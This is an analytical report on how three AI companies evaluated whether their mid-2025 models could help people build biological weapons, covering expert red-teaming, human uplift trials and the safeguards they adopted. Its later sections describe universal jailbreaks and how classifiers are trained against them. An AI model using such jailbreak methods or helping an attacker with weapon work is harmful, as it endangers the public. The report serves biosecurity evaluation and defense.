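The Deloitte team reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a biological weapon. It answered more accurately and completely than earlier models in some areas, but still performed poorly in other key areas. The team judged that Claude Sonnet 4 had improved a little, but not enough to increase harm. Both models made critical errors that would have prevented success "for many actors", which does not rule out that a few would notice and correct them.

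Eight SecureBio staff members tested ChatGPT agent and gave OpenAI a similar assessment. They rated the agent about equal to o3, except on tasks that required it to find and combine many sources, where they rated it better. They described some of the resulting abilities as qualitatively new and particularly useful to a malicious actor.

OpenAI also invited seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent and then fill in a survey. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The agent performed about as well as a specialist when the experts asked for knowledge or troubleshooting, but it did worse when it had to operate software or carry out a task online, possibly because of technical glitches and incomplete answers. A more reliable version of the agent might therefore have scored higher without knowing any more biology.

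Google DeepMind had eight internal and seven external experts assess Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. They examined every stage of an attack by someone with few resources, in scenarios Google chose because earlier results suggested a possible problem. The experts estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that it offered substantial uplift over web search in some parts of the process. Independent groups also tested the model, but had only interim results when it was released. They found its answers specific and sometimes usable, but inconsistent, with occasional inaccuracies that only an expert would recognise.

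### Who would gain most

OpenAI's seven experts expected the agent to be most useful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already had laboratory experience and judgement. It might do days of research for them in minutes. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still lack the practical skills and the ability to tell good advice from bad. Even semi-experienced users could lose months of work and thousands of dollars by following incorrect details from the agent.

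This finding doesn't match OpenAI's threshold well, because High capability concerns novices, who have less training than a graduate student with laboratory experience. The experts' most relevant comment on the threshold was that the real threat comes from a resourceful novice who is willing to persist. The errors are therefore less reassuring if the attacker is patient. The attackers in Anthropic's threat model have up to a year, so they could recover from one mistake that set them back a few months, provided they could work out what had gone wrong.

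However, more expertise does not always mean more uplift. OpenAI hired Signature Science, which specialises in life sciences for national security, to test whether ChatGPT agent could help design new biological threats. Its experts found that the model summarised the published literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources. They rated no session as reaching "Critical", OpenAI's threshold above High. Anthropic had one bioengineering and biosecurity expert spend two days on a similar question for Opus 4. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged the model about as capable overall as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This assessment supported Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 did not need the CBRN-4 safeguards.

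These results suggest that the mid-2025 models were most helpful to people with intermediate expertise, who know enough to use an answer but do not already know it. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of people answering different questions.

### How much weight each company gave the experts

Google gave expert judgement the most explicit weight. It named the red-teaming among the "primary drivers" of the Deep Think alert.

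Anthropic listed "more concerning behavior in expert red-teaming sessions" among several signs that Opus 4 was more capable than its predecessor. It had also asked Deloitte whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. This was very close to the question Anthropic itself had to decide, and test scores don't measure it directly. The Deloitte team also placed Sonnet 4 near 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4, which helped justify giving the two new models different safeguards.

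OpenAI did not specify how much weight it gave the experts' views. It justified the July decision by citing an incremental improvement over its earlier models, and SecureBio's description of new abilities supports that claim better than most of the automated scores, which had barely changed. In the August system card for GPT-5, however, OpenAI (2025) reported that SecureBio's manual red-teaming found the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3, and it reported no new survey like the one with seven experts. Expert judgement therefore helps explain why OpenAI activated the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, but not why it extended them to GPT-5.

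### How the designs compare

The table covers the main assessments of the three models that came first: Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Deep Think.

| Assessment | People | Time | Version of the model | Compared with | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, for Anthropic | number not given | three days | helpful-only and standard | other Claude models | short summary |
| SecureBio, for OpenAI | eight staff, including two virologists | about ten hours of red-teaming by the virologists | helpful-only | o3 and other earlier models | detailed summary |
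| Signature Science, for OpenAI | number not given | not given | before safeguards | existing resources | no session rated Critical |
| Outside experts, for OpenAI | seven | three to five hours each | helpful-only | models and resources they knew | average rating and summary |
| Google's panel | eight internal, seven external | not given | without the new mitigations | web search | summary without the estimates |

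All of these assessments were short, while an attacker might work with a model for months. OpenAI's seven experts, for example, spent a combined 21 to 35 hours with the agent. Short sessions could miss help that builds up slowly, the kind that worried Anthropic's advisers most. The assessments could also miss errors that only appear in lab work, because the experts judged the models' answers and did not report testing them in a laboratory.

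The experts also used different baselines. Google's experts compared the model with web search, which is close to the baseline in Google's own threshold. SecureBio compared ChatGPT agent mainly with o3, which can reveal an improvement but not how far either model is from OpenAI's threshold, because that threshold has a 2021 baseline.

### Small panels without a common scale

The panel had only seven experts, so if one had given ChatGPT agent a 3 instead of a 9, the average rating would have fallen by almost a full point. OpenAI did not publish the spread of the ratings, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed.

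None of the companies reported hiding the model's identity from these experts. People who know they are testing the newest model may expect it to be better and look for evidence of that. In August, OpenAI used a stronger design to study a different subject, the planning of violent attacks. It asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to compare gpt-5-thinking and o3 without telling them which model was which. They judged gpt-5-thinking's answers safer 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%). That campaign measured the safety of answers, but a company could use the same method to compare the biological abilities of two helpful-only models.

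The panels' results also can't be converted into one another. Deloitte wrote a report with no fixed threshold, OpenAI's seven experts gave ratings out of ten, and Google's experts estimated probabilities and time saved. Google's questions come closest to the quantity that its threshold describes, but its experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, so the same relative increase could mean different amounts of added risk. For example, if a model doubles an attacker's chances, it adds one percentage point for an expert who starts from 1% and twenty for an expert who starts from 20%.

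Part of this disagreement probably comes from an unsettled question about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is to making a weapon. Most of the experts Anthropic surveyed considered it an important barrier, but some thought its importance might be overstated. An expert in the first group will be less worried by an excellent written answer than one in the second. A panel's verdict can therefore depend partly on which experts are chosen.

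Specialists are also poor stand-ins for novices. They know what to ask and which answers to discard, so they may get more out of a model than a novice could. But they may underrate advice that seems obvious to them and would save a beginner weeks. Only a trial with novices can show which effect is larger.

The panels were not equally independent either. More than half of Google's experts worked for Google. Deloitte had also written Anthropic's questions about biological weapons and graded its trial with participants, so anything Deloitte overlooked could affect all three results. In describing its external testing, OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations from "probing", in which experts try a model on real tasks and give the company structured input. The seven-expert survey resembles probing.

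Despite these weaknesses, the experts did not raise the alarm about every model. Deloitte's staff distinguished between two Claude models released on the same day, Anthropic's expert on new weapons found no overall advance in Opus 4, and SecureBio reported that gpt-5-thinking was no great improvement on o3. Their worrying verdicts are more credible because they were also willing to give reassuring ones. The panels also agreed that the models' help was uneven and their errors still serious, which makes it less likely that this finding came from any one panel's method. Together, their judgments are reasonable evidence that the models had become more useful to an attacker, but much weaker evidence of whether any model had crossed a threshold, because no panel measured its findings against a defined line between "some" and "significant" help for the attackers in question.

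### The case for secrecy

Outsiders cannot check most of these judgements because the companies did not publish the scenarios, the conversations or Deloitte's report. Anthropic said it was withholding details of the threats it had studied because publishing them could make misuse more likely, and Google gave the same reason.

This is a serious argument in biology, because an attacker could learn where to use a model from a list of the steps where it helped most, and what to correct from a list of its critical errors. Governments apply the same reasoning even more strictly to nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks but gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance.

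The argument does not apply to everything the companies left out. An attacker would learn nothing useful from the number of Deloitte staff involved, the hours Google's experts worked or how widely the seven ratings varied. OpenAI gave more of this information than the other two. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear and biological security non-profit, praised the ChatGPT agent system card and its external red-teaming for "valuable transparency into both capabilities and limitations".

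Later work by SecureBio shows that evaluators can publish considerably more. In its report on GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026, SecureBio said that three PhD scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience had spent about 22 hours conversing with the model. It described their specialities and aims, and acknowledged that differing safeguards made comparison with GPT-5.4 difficult. It quoted the model's answers on hazardous tasks, replacing the sensitive parts with neutral placeholders. It also reported that when its experts asked GPT-5.5 to plan experiments from a set of samples and a research aim, the plan largely matched an unpublished study that scientists had already carried out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio published a full technical report and said it had kept control of its methods, although OpenAI had suggested ways to draw out the model's abilities.

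Reviewers can also check an expert's verdict without it being published. At Anthropic, a separate team reviewed and criticised the report on each model's capabilities, and the company consulted outside experts on the final results. A second evaluator with access to the sensitive material could repeat the assessment itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed biological evaluations by both SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

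## Trials with human participants

A controlled trial measures how much a model helps a novice, which expert panels can only estimate. Researchers give two groups of similar people the same task, let one group use the model, and compare the results. The companies define the dangerous level in terms of uplift, the help a model gives, and trials come closer than other evidence to measuring it.

Choosing the task is difficult because nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon. Every trial instead uses a substitute, such as a written plan, a quiz or harmless laboratory work. Someone writing a plan never has to notice that a culture is contaminated or work out why an experiment produced nothing. A quiz is even further from real work, because a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next. Laboratory work is a much better substitute, but a laboratory trial takes months. When the companies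 made their decisions in 2025, most of the trials they had published used written tasks.

Early trials found little benefit from using a language model. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, researchers randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The gains from GPT-4 were mild and inconclusive. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cited a 2023 experiment that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model, but argued that Anthropic's own trial of the Claude 4 models showed "clearer warning signs".

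### Anthropic's planning trial

In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, which could use extended thinking and research tools. Participants came from two outside contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric.

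The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, compared with 42% ± 11% for people using Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for people using Opus 4. Anthropic measured uplift both as a ratio to the control group's average score and as a raw gain over it. The ratio was about 2.5 for Opus 4 and 1.7 for Sonnet 4, and the raw gains were 38 and 17 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio, from an earlier round of testing, was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric.

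Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, while a ratio of at least 5, or a raw gain of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

The error ranges are wide enough to include very different levels of risk. If the true averages were 50% with Opus 4 and 38% without it, the ratio would be only 1.3, which would be reassuring. If they were 76% and 12%, the ratio would be 6.3, which is above the threshold for significant risk.

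Combining the ends of both ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, because the two averages are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions. A better calculation depends on what the ± means, which Anthropic did not define. It could be a 95% confidence interval, a standard way of expressing the uncertainty in an average, or the standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants differed. The table gives approximate ratios for each reading, and those for the standard deviation assume nine people per group.

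| Reading of the ± | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of both ranges combined | 1.3 to 6.3 | 0.8 to 4.4 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard deviation among participants | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |

The range for Opus 4 includes 2.8 whichever way the ± is read, so Anthropic was right that this trial could not rule out a worrying level of uplift. The range for Sonnet 4 stays below 2.8 only if the ± is a standard deviation. Anthropic had also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. The trial alone was therefore weak support for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, though the expert red-teaming also supported that decision.

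The marks for significant risk were also impossible to reach with this control group. It averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given a ratio of 4 and a raw gain of 0.75, both below the marks. The trial could therefore show that a model was acceptable but not that it was dangerous. The acceptable limit of 2.8 corresponded to an average of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's average.

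The scores are also hard to translate into real danger. Deloitte gave credit for parts of a plan, but an attacker needs every essential part to work, so a score 2.5 times as high doesn't mean that an attacker is 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic reported that all participants had critical failures. It later wrote that people using the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer than the control group, but a plan with fewer critical failures can still be unworkable. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, and said it had kept a similar uplift threshold for this trial to be conservative.

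Anthropic called the trial controlled, but did not report whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether Deloitte's graders knew who was in which group. With so few participants, one unusually capable person could have shifted a group's average by several points. Still, this was the only trial behind the summer's decisions in which a company reported giving people a model with its safeguards removed. It also showed a clearer difference between Opus 4 and the two Sonnet models than most of the automated tests did.

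### OpenAI's novice quizzes

OpenAI also tested ChatGPT agent with novices. In a first wave, experienced red-teamers without backgrounds in biosafety checked the method. OpenAI then worked with a vendor to recruit contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. One quiz was about a toxin and the other about a bacterial agent. Each person took one quiz with search engines but no language model, and the other with ChatGPT agent.

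| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Bacterial agent | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

These margins are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than a Cohen's *d* of 0.6, which it described as a large effect, not whether the agent helped at all. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Judging from the published margins, 0.6 corresponds to roughly 14 percentage points on the toxin quiz and 16 on the other quiz.

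The tests gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, so there was no sign of an effect that large. Although non-significant results are often uninformative, p-values this high support the conclusion that the effect was smaller than 0.6. Reversing the tests to check for a smaller effect would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. OpenAI therefore had reasonable grounds to say that the agent did not have a large effect on the scores.

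The trial's results do not rule out a moderate effect, such as a true gain of ten points on both quizzes. On the toxin quiz, the average score was 5.8 points higher with the agent, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. On the other quiz, the range runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 11.

A more basic limitation is that participants used a pre-release version of the product, apparently with its protections in place. OpenAI called the exercise a "safeguard test" and cited it as evidence that novices could not assemble dangerous help through a series of smaller requests. The model may have been unable to help them much, or the safeguards may have prevented it from doing so. The distinction matters little for deciding whether the protected product is safe to release, but it is central to deciding whether the model has High capability,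 which depends on what the model could do without protections.

The quizzes took an hour each, so they could also miss help that builds up over the weeks or months an attacker would need in OpenAI's threat model.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

A much larger trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, while OpenAI and Google were making their decisions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices carry out practical work, and the results came out the following February. This appears to be the larger laboratory study that Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring through the Frontier Model Forum with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, since the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded it. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

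The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects and about a third in other sciences and engineering. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols or guidance. They had to work out what materials they needed and find them in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

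Participants had five tasks: practising accurate pipetting, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The researchers treated the cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production tasks as a core sequence that models how someone could build a virus from its genetic code. They kept the tasks separate and used unrelated materials so that nobody could combine the steps into something dangerous.

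The models matched those behind the 2025 decisions fairly well. From the start, participants could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models including o3. GPT-5 became available for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The researchers did not name ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think among the models.

The models ran without safety classifiers, but they were not necessarily helpful-only models, because a model can also learn to refuse requests during training. Refusals were probably less of an obstacle than in a trial about planning an attack, since participants asked about routine techniques and harmless materials.

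Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The researchers had committed in advance to reporting this as their main result, and it shows no sign of uplift. However, it is based on only nine successes, and two more in the language-model group would have given that group the higher rate.

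The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. When they planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% would complete the sequence without language models and 40.4% with them. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It was therefore likely to detect the very large effects many people had expected, but could easily have missed smaller ones that might still matter.

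Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The language-model group also completed the cell culture task about six days earlier. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of these were reached by a larger share of the language-model group.

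To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under their model, there was a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that language models helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

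An uplift of 1.4 on each task could become much larger over a whole project. If a project required three independent tasks and a model made success on each one 1.4 times as likely, the whole project would be almost three times as likely to succeed. But Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so their results do not show this kind of multiplication.

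### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found very different results in another trial from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to complete on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Many of the tasks came from tests the companies had run on their models. Participants could use either the internet alone or the internet and several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4.

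Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for expert virologists. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they averaged 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for novices without models and 31.0% for experts. Experts scored higher than novices with models on the molecular biology test.

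Zhang and colleagues wrote that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" overall, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratios of correct to incorrect answers. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. This is still a large effect and considerably greater than any in the laboratory trial.

The comparison with experts is less reliable. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study gave novices ample time. The written and multiple-choice results also came from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. Some participants had tested language models before. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so the trial provides little evidence about that model.

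The exception was the long-form virology task, on which people without models averaged 58.2% and people with them 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggested this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so participants had to understand the paper rather than find it. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding and selecting information, which fits SecureBio's view that ChatGPT agent's main advantage over o3 was combining many sources. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so the virology result may not be reliable.

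On many tasks, the models alone did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% without a human, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. Novices sometimes failed to ask for the right help or rejected correct answers. A model's high test score can therefore overstate how useful it is to a novice, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

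### How much hands-on skill matters

The contrast between the two 2026 trials supports the view that tacit knowledge is a barrier. If novices cannot learn practical skills from text, improving a model's written answers will help them only up to a point.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people. Access to Claude made no visible difference, but even people using only the internet did surprisingly well at basic procedures. Anthropic suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people believed, but acknowledged that the procedures were fairly simple and the experiment was too small to settle the question.

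*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Participants tried to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five people using ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five using only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are a poor guide to what people could do alone.

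The paper's results after a second attempt are inconsistent. Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that one more person in the control group succeeded, which would bring the total to two of five, but they reported the total as three of five. Four of the five people in the group with the model succeeded. With either control total, the pilot is too small to show uplift, and the researchers did not claim that it did.

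Their observations of how people used AI are more informative, and include obstacles that a written test would not reveal. During preparations, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could respond to video and speech, but it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but some of its answers were so long that they slowed people down.

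Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that hands-on skill matters more for some tasks than for others. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the people without language models succeeded. The researchers had expected this task to be much harder for novices. DNA assembly was more difficult. Besides manual skill, it required participants to choose the correct DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The difficulty was therefore partly a lack of knowledge, which better models could correct.

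That finding is surprising because Opus 4's improvement on Anthropic's long-form virology tests came mainly from designing genetic sequences. One explanation is that Anthropic's testers gave the model specialised tools and refined their prompts, whereas novices had only four hours of general training in using language models. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for analysis. More skilled users might have got better help from the same models.

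Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because video can show techniques that are hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. These impressions are a poor substitute for measuring performance, but they suggest that people overestimated the models until they used them in a laboratory.

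*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, and the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed. That is a fair reading of these trials, which provide good evidence that models help novices find and use biological information, but weaker evidence that models help them complete practical work.

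### Does the laboratory trial undercut the 2025 decisions?

Critics of the 2025 decisions can point out that the largest laboratory trial included Opus 4 throughout and found no increase in the share of novices who completed the core sequence. The participants were also similar to the attackers the companies had defined, since most had a scientific background but little laboratory experience. They had equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Even so, more than nine in ten failed to complete the sequence, with or without a language model.

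The estimated uplift was also modest. The upper end of the interval for a typical task, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic applied its threshold to scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues measured success at practical tasks. But Anthropic acknowledged that written plans were the weaker proxy, so a low result from a laboratory should count for more than a higher one from a planning exercise.

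Part of the case for the precaution is that the trial did not test most of what Anthropic had measured in its planning exercise, since participants did not have to plan an attack or obtain materials. A model could be very helpful with planning but much less helpful in a laboratory. Under the appendix to Anthropic's policy, significant help with *obtaining* a weapon could be enough on its own.

Participants also had only eight weeks of half-days, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks at home, while the attackers Anthropic was worried about could work for up to a year. People with language models tended to get further through the procedures, so more of them might have finished with extra time. They might also have become stuck at the same difficult steps as everyone else, and the trial's results don't show which would have happened.

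Hong and colleagues cautioned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models. Attackers might be more skilled at using AI, or might give a model specialised tools. The novices in this trial also differed from the graduate students and researchers in neighbouring fields whom OpenAI's experts expected to gain most. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that people with more biology experience benefited more in cell culture, but nearly all participants had very little experience, so this result provides almost no information about trained scientists.

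Whether an uplift of this size is "significant" is also a matter of judgement. If 6.6% of novices could complete the core sequence without a language model, an uplift of 1.32 would raise that to about 8.7%, or two more people in every hundred. An uplift of 2.35, the upper end of the interval, would raise it to about 15.5%, or nine more in every hundred. A company worried about a single successful attack could reasonably consider either increase important, while another could consider the first too small to matter.

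None of the companies had Hong and colleagues' results when they made their decisions, and Anthropic released Opus 4 more than a month before the trial began. In May 2025, its best evidence from human participants was a laboratory pilot with eight people and a planning exercise that could not rule out a worrying level of uplift. A later finding that the practical uplift was probably modest does not make the precaution unreasonable.

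The results count against any claim that the mid-2025 models had definitely crossed the threshold, at least for novices doing laboratory work. They are also much stronger evidence of lower risk than anything the companies had in 2025. With these results in May, Anthropic could have argued more convincingly that Opus 4 did not greatly help novices in practice. It would still have had to explain the higher scores in its planning trial and the possibility of a doubling in laboratory success.

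The results, however, came out too late to settle what to do about current models. Anthropic had said in September 2025 that the study would be important to its assessment of risk, but by the time the results came out, it had already released Claude Opus 4.6, and the models in the trial were between six months and a year old. To apply the results to a newer model, researchers would need to know how much more capable it is than the models in the trial, and for that the companies must still rely on automated tests and expert judgement.

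## The safeguards each company switched on

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had to decide what kind of attack to defend against without knowing how much their models would help an attacker. All three assumed that an attacker would ask the model many questions over weeks or months. Most of the safeguards they introduced between May and August 2025 depend on that assumption.

### An attacker who keeps asking

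Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the redacted version of an internal document, gives the fullest account of the company's safeguards. Anthropic expected a non-expert to need "substantial and persistent guidance, involving dozens of queries over extended periods of time".

OpenAI reached a similar view by working through an attack in stages. With outside biosecurity experts, it mapped how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and listed dozens of techniques for its phases. It called a step critical if failing there would stop or badly delay the attacker, several types of attacker would have to take it, and AI could play a central part in it. OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. Google DeepMind also looked for the steps where a project would stall. It wrote that substantial progress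 would require many interactions, which would give its safeguards more chances to detect the attempt.

The assumption matters because no filter is perfect. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in ten, and later review detects 1% of the blocked requests. Someone who needs a single answer will be blocked about nine times on average before getting it, with roughly a 9% chance of being detected. Someone who needs thirty different answers will be blocked about 270 times, and the chance of detection rises to about 93%. Repairs also work better against long projects, because fixing a weakness within a week can stop someone in their second month of work but not someone who needed only an afternoon.

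A universal jailbreak would defeat this reasoning, because it would produce the thirtieth answer as easily as the first and leave no trail of blocked requests. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore made universal jailbreaks their main target. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper behind the company's new filters, explains that non-experts in particular would need one because they cannot check scientific claims, and so need reliably correct, detailed answers to nearly every question that comes up. Anthropic did not design its new measures to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions.

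Anthropic's assumption that an attacker would have to come back for more help is plausible, but the evidence for it was limited. Anthropic acknowledged that a non-expert might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. It had no confident view of how likely this was, "provisionally excluded" such cases from its main analysis, and accepted that its protection against them was weaker. Its two-day planning trial had tested something close to this case. Opus 4 raised scores sharply, but every plan still had critical failures, which supports the assumption.

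A person can ask dozens of questions in an afternoon, but the work takes longer, mainly because later questions depend on what happens in the laboratory. The assumption that someone would need help over many weeks is therefore strongest for practical troubleshooting and weakest for planning. Anthropic expected a publicly known and highly effective universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The days without one would seriously hamper someone who needed help every day, but would matter less to someone who needed it only occasionally.

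The assumption also helped Anthropic decide what counted as complying with its own policy. The ASL-3 Standard requires protections that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely routes to harm and place significant obstacles along them. It considered a stricter reading, which would have required it to guard against every route or block every attempt, but rejected it as disproportionate.

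### Training the model to hold back

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests under the ASL-2 Standard, and it did the same with Opus 4. It did not consider this enough, because publicly known universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models at the time.

OpenAI based its training on three categories of biological content:

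- *Biological weaponization* covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders.
- *High-risk dual-use biology* covers help that would meaningfully assist someone in designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. Vaccine and drug research can fall into this category.
- *Low-risk dual-use biology* covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work or obtain materials.

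OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse every request in the first category and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics. In its June announcement, OpenAI had said it wanted answers to support an expert's understanding but lack the detail a novice would need.

These rules restrict more people than OpenAI's High capability threshold required. That threshold concerns novices, but OpenAI's advisers identified a second danger, that the model could directly help experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats. OpenAI decided to guard against that too before launch. The rules therefore also restrict legitimate scientists, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same laboratory detail.

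Google reported "model-level" interventions for Deep Think without saying whether they included new training on CBRN topics. The model card lists general safety methods, such as filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model on human feedback, but Google did not link any of them to the CBRN alert.

### Checking requests and answers as they occur

Anthropic's main new protection was a pair of real-time classifiers, one that screens the user's input and one that screens the model's output. They are called *Constitutional Classifiers* because Anthropic generates their training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited uses. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups: prohibited, possibly legitimate but relevant to its threat models, and clearly acceptable. The middle group resembles OpenAI's high-risk dual-use category, but Anthropic did not explain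 which uses in that group its classifiers block.

Sharma and colleagues described how to turn such a list into a working filter. A helpful-only model writes requests covering each category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers vary the examples by paraphrasing and translating them and by adding known jailbreak techniques, and they ask a model to invent new attacks. They also add a large pool of harmless material collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. Finally, they fine-tune language models on this data to tell harmful text from harmless text.

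The list of permitted uses is as necessary as the list of prohibited ones, because without examples of ordinary chemistry or biology, a classifier could learn to block anything that sounds scientific. A written list also makes the system easier to change. If Anthropic's view of the threat shifts, it can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

The output classifier has a harder job than the input classifier, because users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it. It therefore has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₖ is the estimate after *k* tokens, training minimises

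λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σₖ (error of *p*ₖ as a prediction of *y*)

The sum penalises the classifier for every token at which its estimate is wrong, so training favours recognising a harmful answer early. The first term, weighted by λ, is a standard guard against overfitting. When the estimate passes a set level, the system stops the answer. The input classifier catches requests designed to get around the output classifier.

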